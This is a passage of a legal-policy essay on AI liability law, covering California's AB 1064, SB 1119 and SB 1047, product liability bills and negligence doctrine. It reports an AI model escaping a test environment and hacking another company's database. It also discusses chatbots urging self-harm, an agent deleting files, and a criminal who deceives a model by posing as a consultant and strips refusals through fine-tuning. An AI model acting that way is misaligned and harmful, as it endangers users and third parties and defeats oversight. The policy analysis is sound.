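The word "foreseeably" could soften the test or make almost no difference. Developers know that language models occasionally act contrary to their training, so every developer can foresee at least one failure in 10 million conversations. If that is enough to make harm foreseeable, AB 1064 would have banned nearly every companion chatbot for children, as Newsom feared.

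A court might instead have asked whether a failure was likely enough that a sensible company would expect it in normal use. The legislature's own summary gives this reading some support, since it describes late amendments as narrowing the bill to chatbots that "foreseeably engage in the most egregiously harmful behaviors". Testers can estimate how often a chatbot engages in a behavior, which is its propensity, whereas its capabilities include whatever a determined teenager can extract with a clever prompt. The phrase "foreseeably capable" does not distinguish between the two, and companies would have had to wait for a judge to decide which one they needed to test.

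A standard based on rates would also give companies proper credit for safeguards. Suppose a model fails in one of every thousand conversations, and a separate filter catches 99% of those failures. Over 10 million conversations, the filter would cut the number of harmful ones from 10,000 to about 100. The chatbot would still be capable of causing harm in the strict sense, so a law that requires incapability would treat it the same with or without the filter.

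Legislators have an understandable reason to avoid setting a rate. If they allowed one failure in a million conversations, they would be openly accepting that chatbots will encourage some children to hurt themselves. A duty of reasonable care, like the one in Title I, sets no figure. The FTC could examine what tests a company ran, what it found and what further precautions would have cost, and it could find a breach after a single death or no breach after several. Title I is therefore the vaguer of the two duties, but it is the one a careful company could satisfy.

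Another part of Blackburn's draft, Title V, depends on the developer's state of mind. It would be an offence to design, develop or offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it encourages suicide, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000. A company that tested well and fixed problems promptly would have a reasonable defence. One that avoided testing might be reckless, but it might also be harder to prosecute because it would have fewer records of what it knew.

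Even a very low failure rate is not very reassuring for the nerve-agent assistant, because the calculation above describes typical conversations. A poisoner will rephrase a refused request hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once. Testers therefore have to imitate attackers, and if they fail to get past the safeguards, that shows only that this team did not manage it with the time and methods it had. A law that required proof of incapability would be even harder to satisfy for weapons than for companionship.

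### The California bill that followed

When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he promised to work on another bill based on SB 243. Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure in early 2026 but halted it after child-safety and civil society groups objected. The legislature then took up SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). The Assembly passed it on August 31, after two rounds of amendments that month (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). On September 10, Newsom signed a group of bills to protect children online, which included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

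The committee's analysis describes the bill as it stood in June, before the August amendments. That version combined several units of duty:

- The company had to assess the risks to children from the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation", and take reasonable measures to reduce them.
- Several features had protective default settings that only a parent could change. These included a limit of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, a ban on push notifications at certain times, and the deletion of conversations within 48 hours.
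- The company had to implement measures to prevent certain behaviours, such as encouraging specified kinds of harm, claiming to be human, or discouraging a child from confiding in a responsible adult.
- Independent auditors would examine each company every year and send their reports to the state attorney general.

Industry groups opposed this version as too prescriptive and burdensome, nearly the opposite of ITIF's complaint that Blackburn's duty is too vague. Both objections are hard to satisfy at once, because rules detailed enough to give companies certainty also limit their freedom.

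The list of behaviours included "excessively sycophantic" responses. The bill defined these as validation that is given mainly to keep users engaged, or has that effect, and is likely to substantially impair a user's autonomy or judgement. So California tried to directly regulate the trained behaviour that the Raines' lawyers had to present as a design defect. Researchers can measure something close to it. In a Stanford study that the committee cites, AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct 49% more often on average than human answers did. An auditor could run a similar comparison on each new version of a chatbot without having to prove that the chatbot never flatters anyone.

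The June text still referred to measures that "prevent" these behaviours, which, read literally, would bring back the problem of proving that something never happens. But public prosecutors could seek civil penalties only for negligent violations, at up to $5,000 per child, and intentional ones, at up to $15,000 per child. A company that had tested carefully and corrected the problems it found would have had a good defence against those penalties, even if a rare failure still occurred.

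## Product liability bills: can a general ability be a defect?

Blackburn's chatbot duty and the California bills mostly protect people who use a chatbot. Product liability also protects bystanders, so a pedestrian can sue over a car's faulty brakes. Two proposals would apply it to AI, which would help people injured by someone else's use of a model, though these plaintiffs would usually have to identify a defect. A dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, is hard to call a defect when many customers want it for good reasons.

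### The model bill and the AI LEAD Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would make every "frontier AI model" a product, even one delivered as an online service, and would treat the developer as its manufacturer. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or that nobody had foreseen the harmful output.

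The bill defines a "frontier" model as one that can perform tasks in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, and whose capabilities could cause death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure if it ran without meaningful human control. The range of tasks depends on "what the model is capable of performing", whether the ability came from the original design or later fine-tuning. A company therefore could not avoid the law by marketing a powerful general model as a writing aid.

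The bill's definition is broader than the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which describes the covered models as those trained with 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill also counts anyone who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model as a frontier developer, whether or not they meet that threshold. A small companion chatbot that could drive a teenager to despair might qualify, however little computing power went into it.

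U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a program that suggests films. It has no separate category for frontier models. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup lists it as in committee.

| | Model bill | AI LEAD Act |
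|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A state's | Congress |
| Product | A frontier AI model | Any AI system |
| Abilities nobody intended | Help decide whether the model is "frontier" | Part of the product's "design" |
| Defective design | Existing state law, plus factors on human control, safety protocols and testing | A reasonable alternative design existed, or the design was "manifestly unreasonable" |
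| Help with proof | A court may assume the worst about missing safety records | A court may infer a defect from the kind of accident |

The AI LEAD Act defines "design" to include training and unexpected abilities, in much the same words that Blackburn's draft later used. This wording deals with the objection that nobody designed an ability that emerged in training. But a plaintiff would still have to show what was wrong with the design, usually by describing a safer one.

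The Act also allows a strict liability claim for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse. A developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". The provision requiring an alternative design refers to the claim for careless design, so a plaintiff might argue that the strict liability claim doesn't need one. A court could easily disagree, because that provision also uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous".

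In the model bill, a model's abilities determine whether the law applies, but they don't make the model defective. Courts would consider whether a person could genuinely direct and override the model, and whether the developer had tested for dangerous abilities, controlled access, monitored use, and built refusals that could withstand foreseeable tricks.

The factor about human control suits accidents better than crimes. If an AI agent starts deleting a firm's files by mistake, a requirement that someone approve each action could prevent the damage. The same requirement wouldn't stop a criminal who is using the agent to break into the firm, because he would be the one approving its actions.

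### A skill that serves repair and attack

Skill at finding software flaws shows why it is hard to treat an ability as a defect. Ramakrishnan thinks that finding flaws in simple code, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and running a long attack on critical infrastructure without help differ in risk but not in any deep conceptual way. A law that named one of these abilities as a defect would have to draw a fairly arbitrary line, and training that removed the ability might also damage skills that ordinary programmers use.

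Some invented figures show how a court might apply the risk-utility test. They give the annual effects of three versions of a model, in millions of dollars.

| Version | Losses from attacks it enables | Losses that defenders prevent with it | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full skill for anyone | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Skill removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full skill for verified users only | 100 | 900 | 800 |

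Removing the skill would prevent $400 million in harm from attacks but lose $1 billion in protection, so it would not be a reasonable alternative design. Verifying users would add $200 million in benefit, so it would be reasonable if it cost less than that. A plaintiff could therefore win by arguing that the missing user check was a defect, but not by arguing that the skill was.

If defenders prevented only a tenth as much harm, the unrestricted version would do $300 million more harm than good, and even the restricted version would do $10 million more. Removing the skill would then be the best design, so a general ability can be a defect in principle. Nobody has reliable figures for such a comparison, and they would change as other companies caught up. Ramakrishnan expects that once many models can attack computer systems, publishing another may sometimes help defenders more than attackers.

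### Why courts rarely condemn a whole category

The closest precedents concern products whose danger is part of their use. As Twerski and Henderson said of alcohol, courts won't call a whole product category defective when no safer version exists. The Restatement (Third) takes the same approach to firearms and above-ground swimming pools.

In *McCarthy v. Olin Corp.* (1997), victims of a 1993 shooting on a Long Island commuter train sued the maker of the gunman's hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact and make wounds worse. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because the bullets had worked as intended. Similarly, an AI model that finds a real flaw in a hospital's software has worked as intended.

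Courts may also judge a product by what its buyers expect. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a criminal had turned fertilizer into a bomb. The court dismissed the claim because the plaintiff could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the expectations of the injured person should matter, not the farmer's. The objection is stronger for AI, because a burglar may buy access to a model and find that it does what he expected.

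The best-known exception for guns is *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), in which Maryland's highest court allowed crime victims to sue the makers of cheap, easily concealed handguns, although it did not find the guns defective. The state legislature overturned the rule three years later.

The Restatement's exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, which the AI LEAD Act repeats, applies only to products that are very dangerous and have little social value. The Restatement's example is an exploding novelty cigar. A model trained only to write ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay, might qualify. A general assistant with the same skill almost certainly would not, because it also repairs software, teaches students and drafts letters.

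The comparison with bullets is limited because a bullet manufacturer cannot see where each bullet goes, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can read requests, verify customers and close accounts. Much therefore depends on how the court defines the product category. If the category is assistants that can find software flaws, removing that skill would make the product less useful. A plaintiff would do better with a narrower category, assistants that give anonymous strangers full use of the skill, because a safer version of that product exists and the missing safeguard becomes the defect.

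### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main form of liability for general-purpose models. A company can handle a dangerous model carelessly in many ways that involve neither a sale nor a defect:

- **Weak security.** A thief steals the weights from a poorly protected server. In 2008 Florida's highest court recognised a similar duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal use.
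- **Release to the wrong people.** The company gives the model to an outside tester without checking him properly, and he misuses it.
- **Open release.** The company publishes the weights for anyone to download. Without a commercial motive, this is almost certainly not the kind of distribution that product liability covers.
- **Internal use.** The company uses an unreleased model as a sales agent. The model encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, and he attacks the brother.

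Even after an ordinary sale, the careless act may lie outside the product. If employees assigned to review suspicious accounts ignore the warnings, for example, the fault lies with them, and a better-designed model might not have helped. California's standard jury instructions direct jurors to the product in a design case and to the company's conduct in a negligence case.

The model bill partly closes the gap by treating security, monitoring and testing as evidence of whether a product is defective. It also preserves negligence claims. But it does not explicitly remove the usual requirement of a sale or distribution, so its effect on stolen or internal models is uncertain. The AI LEAD Act counts companies that build AI for their own use as developers, but it judges a design "at the time of sale or distribution", and a purely internal model is never sold or distributed.

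In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Bryan Choi (2024) makes the broader objection that product liability rests on a legal fiction, that a product can be at fault independently of the people who made it. The fiction may be useful for goods that are finished when sold, but he fears that with AI it encourages developers to release models for others to adapt and then disclaim responsibility for the results. He wants courts to examine how people designed, tested and maintained the system.

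Choi thinks courts might judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of their profession. Experts disagree about how to build AI safely, so a developer could follow any recognised school of thought. Expert witnesses would have to explain industry practice in court, and clearly unacceptable conduct would still lead to liability. But a few companies build the most powerful models and would largely set their own custom, so if all of them rushed their testing, the custom might protect them all. The 1932 tugboat ruling, in which following industry practice was no excuse, is a safer precedent for the public.

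Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees with Choi and prefers to examine defects rather than the "often-opaque practices of AI developers". She also argues that the threat of lawsuits makes companies test their products and keep monitoring them after sale, as drug companies do. Ramakrishnan is less optimistic, because a developer that investigates a danger may create evidence for its opponents. Sharkey's comparison with drugs supports combining lawsuits with regulation more than lawsuits alone, because regulators already require drug companies to run trials and update warnings. Sharkey favours this combination, and Ramakrishnan also concludes that AI needs regulation before harm occurs.

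### When a model malfunctions

Negligence plaintiffs must prove the company was careless, which can be expensive even when a model has behaved outrageously. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a *behavioral malfunction doctrine*. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful.

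He suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the conduct would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, or whether it violated a clear safety expectation. A chatbot that urged a user to kill himself would be malfunctioning under both tests. Product liability already has a similar rule, and the AI LEAD Act includes a version of it.

The doctrine would help a plaintiff less when a model does useful work for a criminal. Suppose the criminal convincingly poses as a hospital's security consultant and asks the model to help find flaws in the hospital's systems. A human expert could be deceived in the same way without committing a crime, so the model has not obviously malfunctioned. The plaintiff would have a stronger case if the criminal had openly said he wanted to extort money, or if the model had gone on to attack a second hospital by itself.

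Two proposals from October 2026 also focus on what AI agents do. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under a rule about incidents, courts would not have to decide whether the ability to hack is itself a defect.

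### What victims can prove

The strongest practical objection to negligence is that the company holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues, "Victims can't prove what they can't see". It summarises a second model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. A catastrophe would mean at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

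This argument also counts against the institute's product liability bill. The institute calls proof of negligence *or defect* an "impossible burden", and a plaintiff with a design claim needs much of the same information about training and testing. The product bill reduces the problem, though, by requiring developers to keep safety records for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could assume the records would have hurt the developer's case.

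Ramakrishnan replies that a court can judge a developer without understanding its model's inner workings, by examining company policies, release decisions and accident rates, as courts do in cases about cars. He concedes that plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many independent experts used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

Causation is a harder problem, as in the Raines' complaint about missing tests. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that victims will struggle to show that a missing precaution would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax this requirement when evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, the court held that if conduct is negligent because it raises the risk of a particular accident, and that accident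 happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

Strict liability would avoid much of this dispute, but it could discourage useful abilities. In the earlier example, the developer would pay for $400 million in attacks without receiving the $1 billion that defenders saved. Unless customers paid enough to cover that liability, the developer would have a reason to remove the skill, even though removing it would leave society worse off. The institute's limit to catastrophes reduces this effect because most misuse would fall below the threshold.

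### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a company sells access to a general-purpose model. Before release, its testers found that the model could break into a simulated hospital network. A criminal opens an account under a false name and tells the model that a hospital has hired him to test its security. The model finds a flaw in the hospital's appointments server, and he uses that flaw to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom.

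An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to another hospital, and the delay leaves her with permanent brain damage. Three weeks earlier, the company's software had flagged the criminal's account. The two employees who reviewed such warnings had a backlog of 9,000 and never looked at this one.

The patient could first sue over a defective product. Either bill would settle whether the model is a product. If she then argued that the skill itself was the defect, the company would reply that hospitals use the same skill to protect themselves, and the company would probably win. She would do better to propose an alternative design that required proof of identity and the hospital's permission before the model gave this kind of help.

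The company might argue that the criminal would have forged the documents, or that the checks would have shut out honest researchers. The unread warning would not fit this claim well under ordinary product law, because the reviewers were not part of the model. The model bill would let the court consider the warning, because monitoring after release is one of the bill's factors.

She could also sue over a *careless release*, which would not require her to call the model defective. She would argue that the company knew the model could break into a hospital, sold it to anonymous customers, and hired two people to review thousands of warnings. Her main evidence would be the test report and the staffing records. The company would argue that it could not have foreseen this particular crime, but its own simulation had involved a hospital.

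The warning would also help her prove causation. She would have to show that a company with a reasonable number of reviewers would have read it within three weeks and closed the account. The company could reply that he would have opened another account or used a competitor's model. A jury might reject that as speculation, especially if the account history showed he had relied on this model throughout.

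She could bring both claims but should keep them distinct. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often refuse to let a jury find that a company *designed* a product negligently if the design was not defective. A claim about access and staffing is less likely to fail for that reason.

The hospital's own claim would be harder. Negligence law often excludes purely financial losses, such as income from cancelled appointments, and lawyers could dispute whether locked records count as damaged property. The AI LEAD Act would explicitly cover financial injury. The institute's strict liability bill would apply only if the shutdown counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, because one injured patient is far below its other thresholds.

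The claims available could depend on how the criminal obtained the model. The table follows Ramakrishnan's account of ordinary tort law, assuming that courts treat AI models as products.

| How he obtained the model | Product liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Paid account | Available if the design was defective | Available if access or monitoring was careless |
| Free download, released for commercial advantage | Arguably available | Available if the release was careless |
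| Free download, no commercial motive | Almost certainly unavailable | Available if the release was careless |
| Theft of the weights | Unavailable | Available if security was careless |
| A dishonest outside tester | Unavailable | Available if the company checked the tester poorly |

If the criminal had downloaded the weights, he might have trained away the model's refusals before using it. Under the model bill, the developer would still count as the manufacturer if it should have known that its release would make this possible. But the model would have run on his own computer, so the developer would have no account history, and the patient might be unable to show which model he had used. The model bill's rule about missing records would not help her, because the developer would never have had a record of the attack. Even strict liability requires proof that the defendant's model was involved.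 A developer that fears lawsuits could therefore have a reason to release the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence law, a jury could at least find that choice careless, if the patient can show whose model it was.

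## California's SB 1047: a duty over producing a model

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have placed a duty of care on developers of the largest AI models, requiring them to take precautions before training began, long before anything like the attack on the hospital could happen. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, maintained in an interview that the bill only required the biggest companies to run safety tests they had already promised to run (*State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, after a long argument over whether a model is the right thing to regulate.

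### The wording of the duty

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) refers to a developer's duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model", or a derivative of one, that poses "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Because of the word "producing", the duty applies when the developer makes the model, before anyone sells it or builds an app on it. Choi welcomed the phrase because it directs attention to the people who build AI systems.

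The bill mentions this duty when it requires the developer to write a safety protocol whose measures, if they worked, would satisfy the duty, but no separate sentence imposes it. The drafters may have assumed that tort law already did. A later clause comes closer to imposing the duty directly by requiring reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks.

"Critical harm" covers four kinds of disaster:

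- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries them out or gives precise instructions;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

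The bill excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

This duty would cover the nerve-agent assistant imagined earlier if its model were large enough. The bill would protect everyone at the concert, including people who had never used the assistant, if the poisoning counted as "mass casualties", which the bill does not define. The developer's best defence would be that chemistry textbooks contain the same information. The state could reply that an untrained poisoner could not have learned from a textbook why his first attempt had failed.

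### Which models the bill covered

A model was "covered" if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Because both conditions had to hold, falling computing prices could raise the number of operations needed for coverage. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million, and only runs of more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations are covered. The bill let a state agency change the operations threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million threshold, which rose only with inflation.

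The bill also had to deal with people who modify someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it on additional data.

| What someone does with a covered model | Status of the result |
|---|---|
| Copies it, or combines it with other software | A derivative |
| Fine-tunes it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for more than $10 million | A new covered model, with a new developer |
| Fine-tunes it with fewer operations, for more than $10 million | A derivative |
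| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Neither, on a literal reading |

The last row looks like a drafting mistake because it leaves out cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, which is probably the most worrying modification. A court might have corrected this, since the bill included an instruction to interpret it liberally. In any case, the original developer had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, and the bill's definition of these included removing safeguards.

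### Before training, use and release

The duties came in stages.

| Moment | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse; be able to shut it down completely; adopt a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of it |
| Before using or releasing the model | Assess whether it is "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm; record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them; add appropriate safeguards |
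| Afterwards | Review its procedures every year; hire an independent auditor every year from 2026; report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours |

The bill would have barred the developer from using or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained. "Use" included work inside the company, so a developer would have had to complete the assessment before using an unreleased model to write its software. Training and evaluation did not count as use, since nobody can assess a model without running it.

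The attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court for an order, which might have stopped a release before anyone was hurt. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

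To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The court would also compare the protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could not defend itself merely by matching its competitors.

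### Reducing a risk without removing an ability

SB 1047 names the model, but it requires the developer to reduce risk rather than remove any particular ability. The developer's tests may take safeguards into account, so it could comply by blocking certain requests or checking who makes them, without changing the assistant's knowledge of chemistry. This largely avoids the problem of separability for a model that runs on the company's own servers. The problem returns when a company publishes the weights, because other people can then train the model to stop refusing.

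Some parts of compliance would have been easy to check, because the protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to see whether the company had followed them. Suppose the protocol required experts to spend 200 hours trying to extract instructions for a weapon. An auditor could confirm the hours, but not whether the experts would have succeeded in the next 50. A court would have to decide whether 200 hours was reasonable.

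A similar difficulty arises because the duty begins before training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. At that stage, an inspector can examine only the security, the shutdown mechanism and the plan. A court would have to wait until the model existed to judge whether the company had taken care to avoid producing a dangerous one.

### Technology or applications

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, argued that legislators were wrong to target the underlying technology and should instead regulate its applications, such as AI in healthcare. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), he compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close or make motors too weak to be useful.

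Ng was criticizing an earlier draft, which he thought might make developers liable for harms they could not rule out. The final bill required reasonable care, which is much easier to provide than a guarantee. But his comparison still applies, because even a careful company cannot know every use of a general-purpose product.

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, instead compares models to explosives in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. He points out that explosives also have good and bad uses, yet the law regulates how companies make them, who may buy them and what sellers must report. The two comparisons differ in how much the product contributes to the harm. A motor is a small, replaceable part of a bomb, whereas the explosive does the damage. A model that corrects a poisoner's spelling resembles the motor, and one that guides him through every step of making a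 nerve agent is closer to the explosive. The bill's phrase "materially enabling" addresses this distinction, although courts would have had to decide how much help is material.

In a pair of newspaper articles (Last and Lekas 2024), Paul Lekas, who represents software companies, objected that SB 1047 would require developers to foresee every misuse without any accepted standard for measuring the risk. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, replied that a law against harmful *uses* would add little, because cyberattacks and biological weapons are already illegal. He thought SB 1047 offered a way to prevent the harm.

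In Frazier and colleagues' interview, Wiener argued that the state should both punish people who misuse AI and expect developers to reduce the risk of misuse, and that the two are "not mutually exclusive". He said some of the people who told him to regulate applications were also opposing bills that did so.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor strengthened the argument about applications. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, may just tell an employee to open an attachment before a deadline. The attachment is the malicious part, and the attacker never gives it to the model. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

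They make a similar point about biological weapons. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most questions about those steps would look like ordinary biology. They conclude that defences should mostly be outside the model, such as email scanners that catch phishing no matter who wrote it. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful no matter what anyone does with them.

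Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a reason not to expect a model to recognise every bad request, but it is weaker against SB 1047, which did not rely on refusals alone. They note that a company hosting a model can review an account's whole history, which is far easier than judging each request separately. The bill would have let a developer count such monitoring among its safeguards.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) takes the more moderate view that some precautions work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right, and it suggests asking who can take each precaution. A hospital can keep a chatbot away from its drug pumps, but it cannot change the training data or decide which strangers may use the model.

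### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto. The first was that a threshold based on cost and computing power might create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be equally dangerous. The second was that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

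These reasons support different changes to the law. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is a better way to identify dangerous models. The second objection is instead a reason to move the law towards regulating uses.

The first reason was stronger. The second somewhat misdescribed the bill, which would have required one assessment of a model's potential for disaster, with no separate review for each use, such as summarising a meeting. The setting matters a great deal for software that evaluates loan applications but much less for a weapon, because the attacker chooses the setting without telling the developer.

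Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had defended the bill as a minimum, a "light touch" first step against foreseeable risks (Bengio, 2024). Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI's capabilities were developing.

### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, whose work on tort law the previous section described, propose a third unit in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers, for example any organisation that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

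Their main evidence against SB 1047's threshold is o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month of the veto. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it performed better when it used more computing power for that reasoning, which does not count as training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, and the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

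The amount of training is also becoming harder to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing power used to generate artificial training data or used in failed runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why the threshold once looked sensible. When progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could track the chips and electricity those runs needed and roughly predict what the next model could do.

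A few invented cases show how the two triggers differ.

| Developer | SB 1047 | Company rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $5 billion a year on AI and trains a model for $300 million | Covered | Covered |
| The same company trains a separate small model for $20 million | Small model not covered | Covered |
| A start-up spends $200 million a year and trains one model for $150 million | Covered, if it uses enough operations | Not covered |

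A company rule can also address dangers that do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models may be dangerous together if one can act independently and the other can provide information about pathogens. SB 1047 included some company-wide precautions, such as making senior staff responsible, but it tied them to covered models.

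Ball and Ramakrishnan are also sceptical of rules about uses, which they think can be more burdensome than rules about models. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. A firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad. And a firm that rents a model can rarely detect deception or other dangerous tendencies that arose in training.

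Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their own trigger would miss dangerous models from smaller companies if dangerous abilities spread widely. The trigger also determines only who is regulated, and they leave open what the law should require, which could range from publishing information to inspections like those at nuclear plants. A duty of care on the company would still need to specify what the company must be careful about.

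### How the arguments have fared

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first gave access to a small group of major technology companies so that they could strengthen their systems. This strongly supports the case for SB 1047, because Anthropic identified the danger in the model before the public had any application of it, and could take a precaution that no hospital or bank could have taken for itself.

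The episode also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the same weights were useful to companies repairing their software and dangerous if criminals had them. Safety depended on who had access and whether the repairs came first. But the developer controlled access, so the importance of context is a reason to regulate the developer's decision to release the weights. Their essay's estimate that open models added little risk in finding software flaws is less accurate now, since it described the models of early 2024.

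In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) object to leaving such decisions to the "internal judgment" of a model's creators. Under SB 1047, the company would still have decided first, but a court could have reviewed its decision.

The US government soon intervened, and it too acted on models. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, recounts that in early June federal authorities barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version. Anthropic had to disable both for every customer, while its other models stayed available. The government began to ease the restriction on June 26 and later lifted it. This weakens the claim that regulating by model is unworkable. It gives less support to computing thresholds, because the order named the two models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that supports Blackburn's chatbot duty,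 complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was regularly blocking releases on "unspecified criteria". SB 1047 would at least have given developers a published standard and a court to apply it.

The strongest evidence against Ng's position came in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked another company's database. Nobody had yet put that model into an application, so a law about applications would have had nothing to regulate. If the model was large enough, SB 1047's requirements on security, shutdown and the safety protocol would already have applied, but its requirement to assess the model before use would not, because OpenAI was still testing it.

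After the veto, Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) that the term "AI safety" had come to mean speculative risks with little basis in science. That description no longer fits cyberattacks. A 2025 California State Senate press release quotes the state's expert working group, which found growing evidence, partly from the companies' own reports, that AI models increase the weapons risks from novices. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wanted California to strengthen SB 53, the narrower transparency law that followed it.

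The case for regulating companies has also become stronger. According to Lawfare, officials in the executive branch were considering a self-regulatory organisation in July 2026. This industry body would be supervised by the government, and its rules would bind every frontier developer. The Cato Institute cites the body that oversees American stockbrokers as a possible example. Such an organisation could update its rules faster than a legislature, but its members would have an interest in keeping them lenient. In August 2026 ARI found that the three leading developers had each retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments, and that no existing law required their precautions to be adequate to the risk. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have required adequate precautions for the models it covered.

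## The EU Code of Practice and the FRONTIER Act: duties triggered by capability

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, both use computing power to decide which models they cover, as SB 1047 did. They then require developers to measure what their models can do and to take further precautions if a model has a dangerous ability. In November 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how capable a model may become in general.

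### The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk

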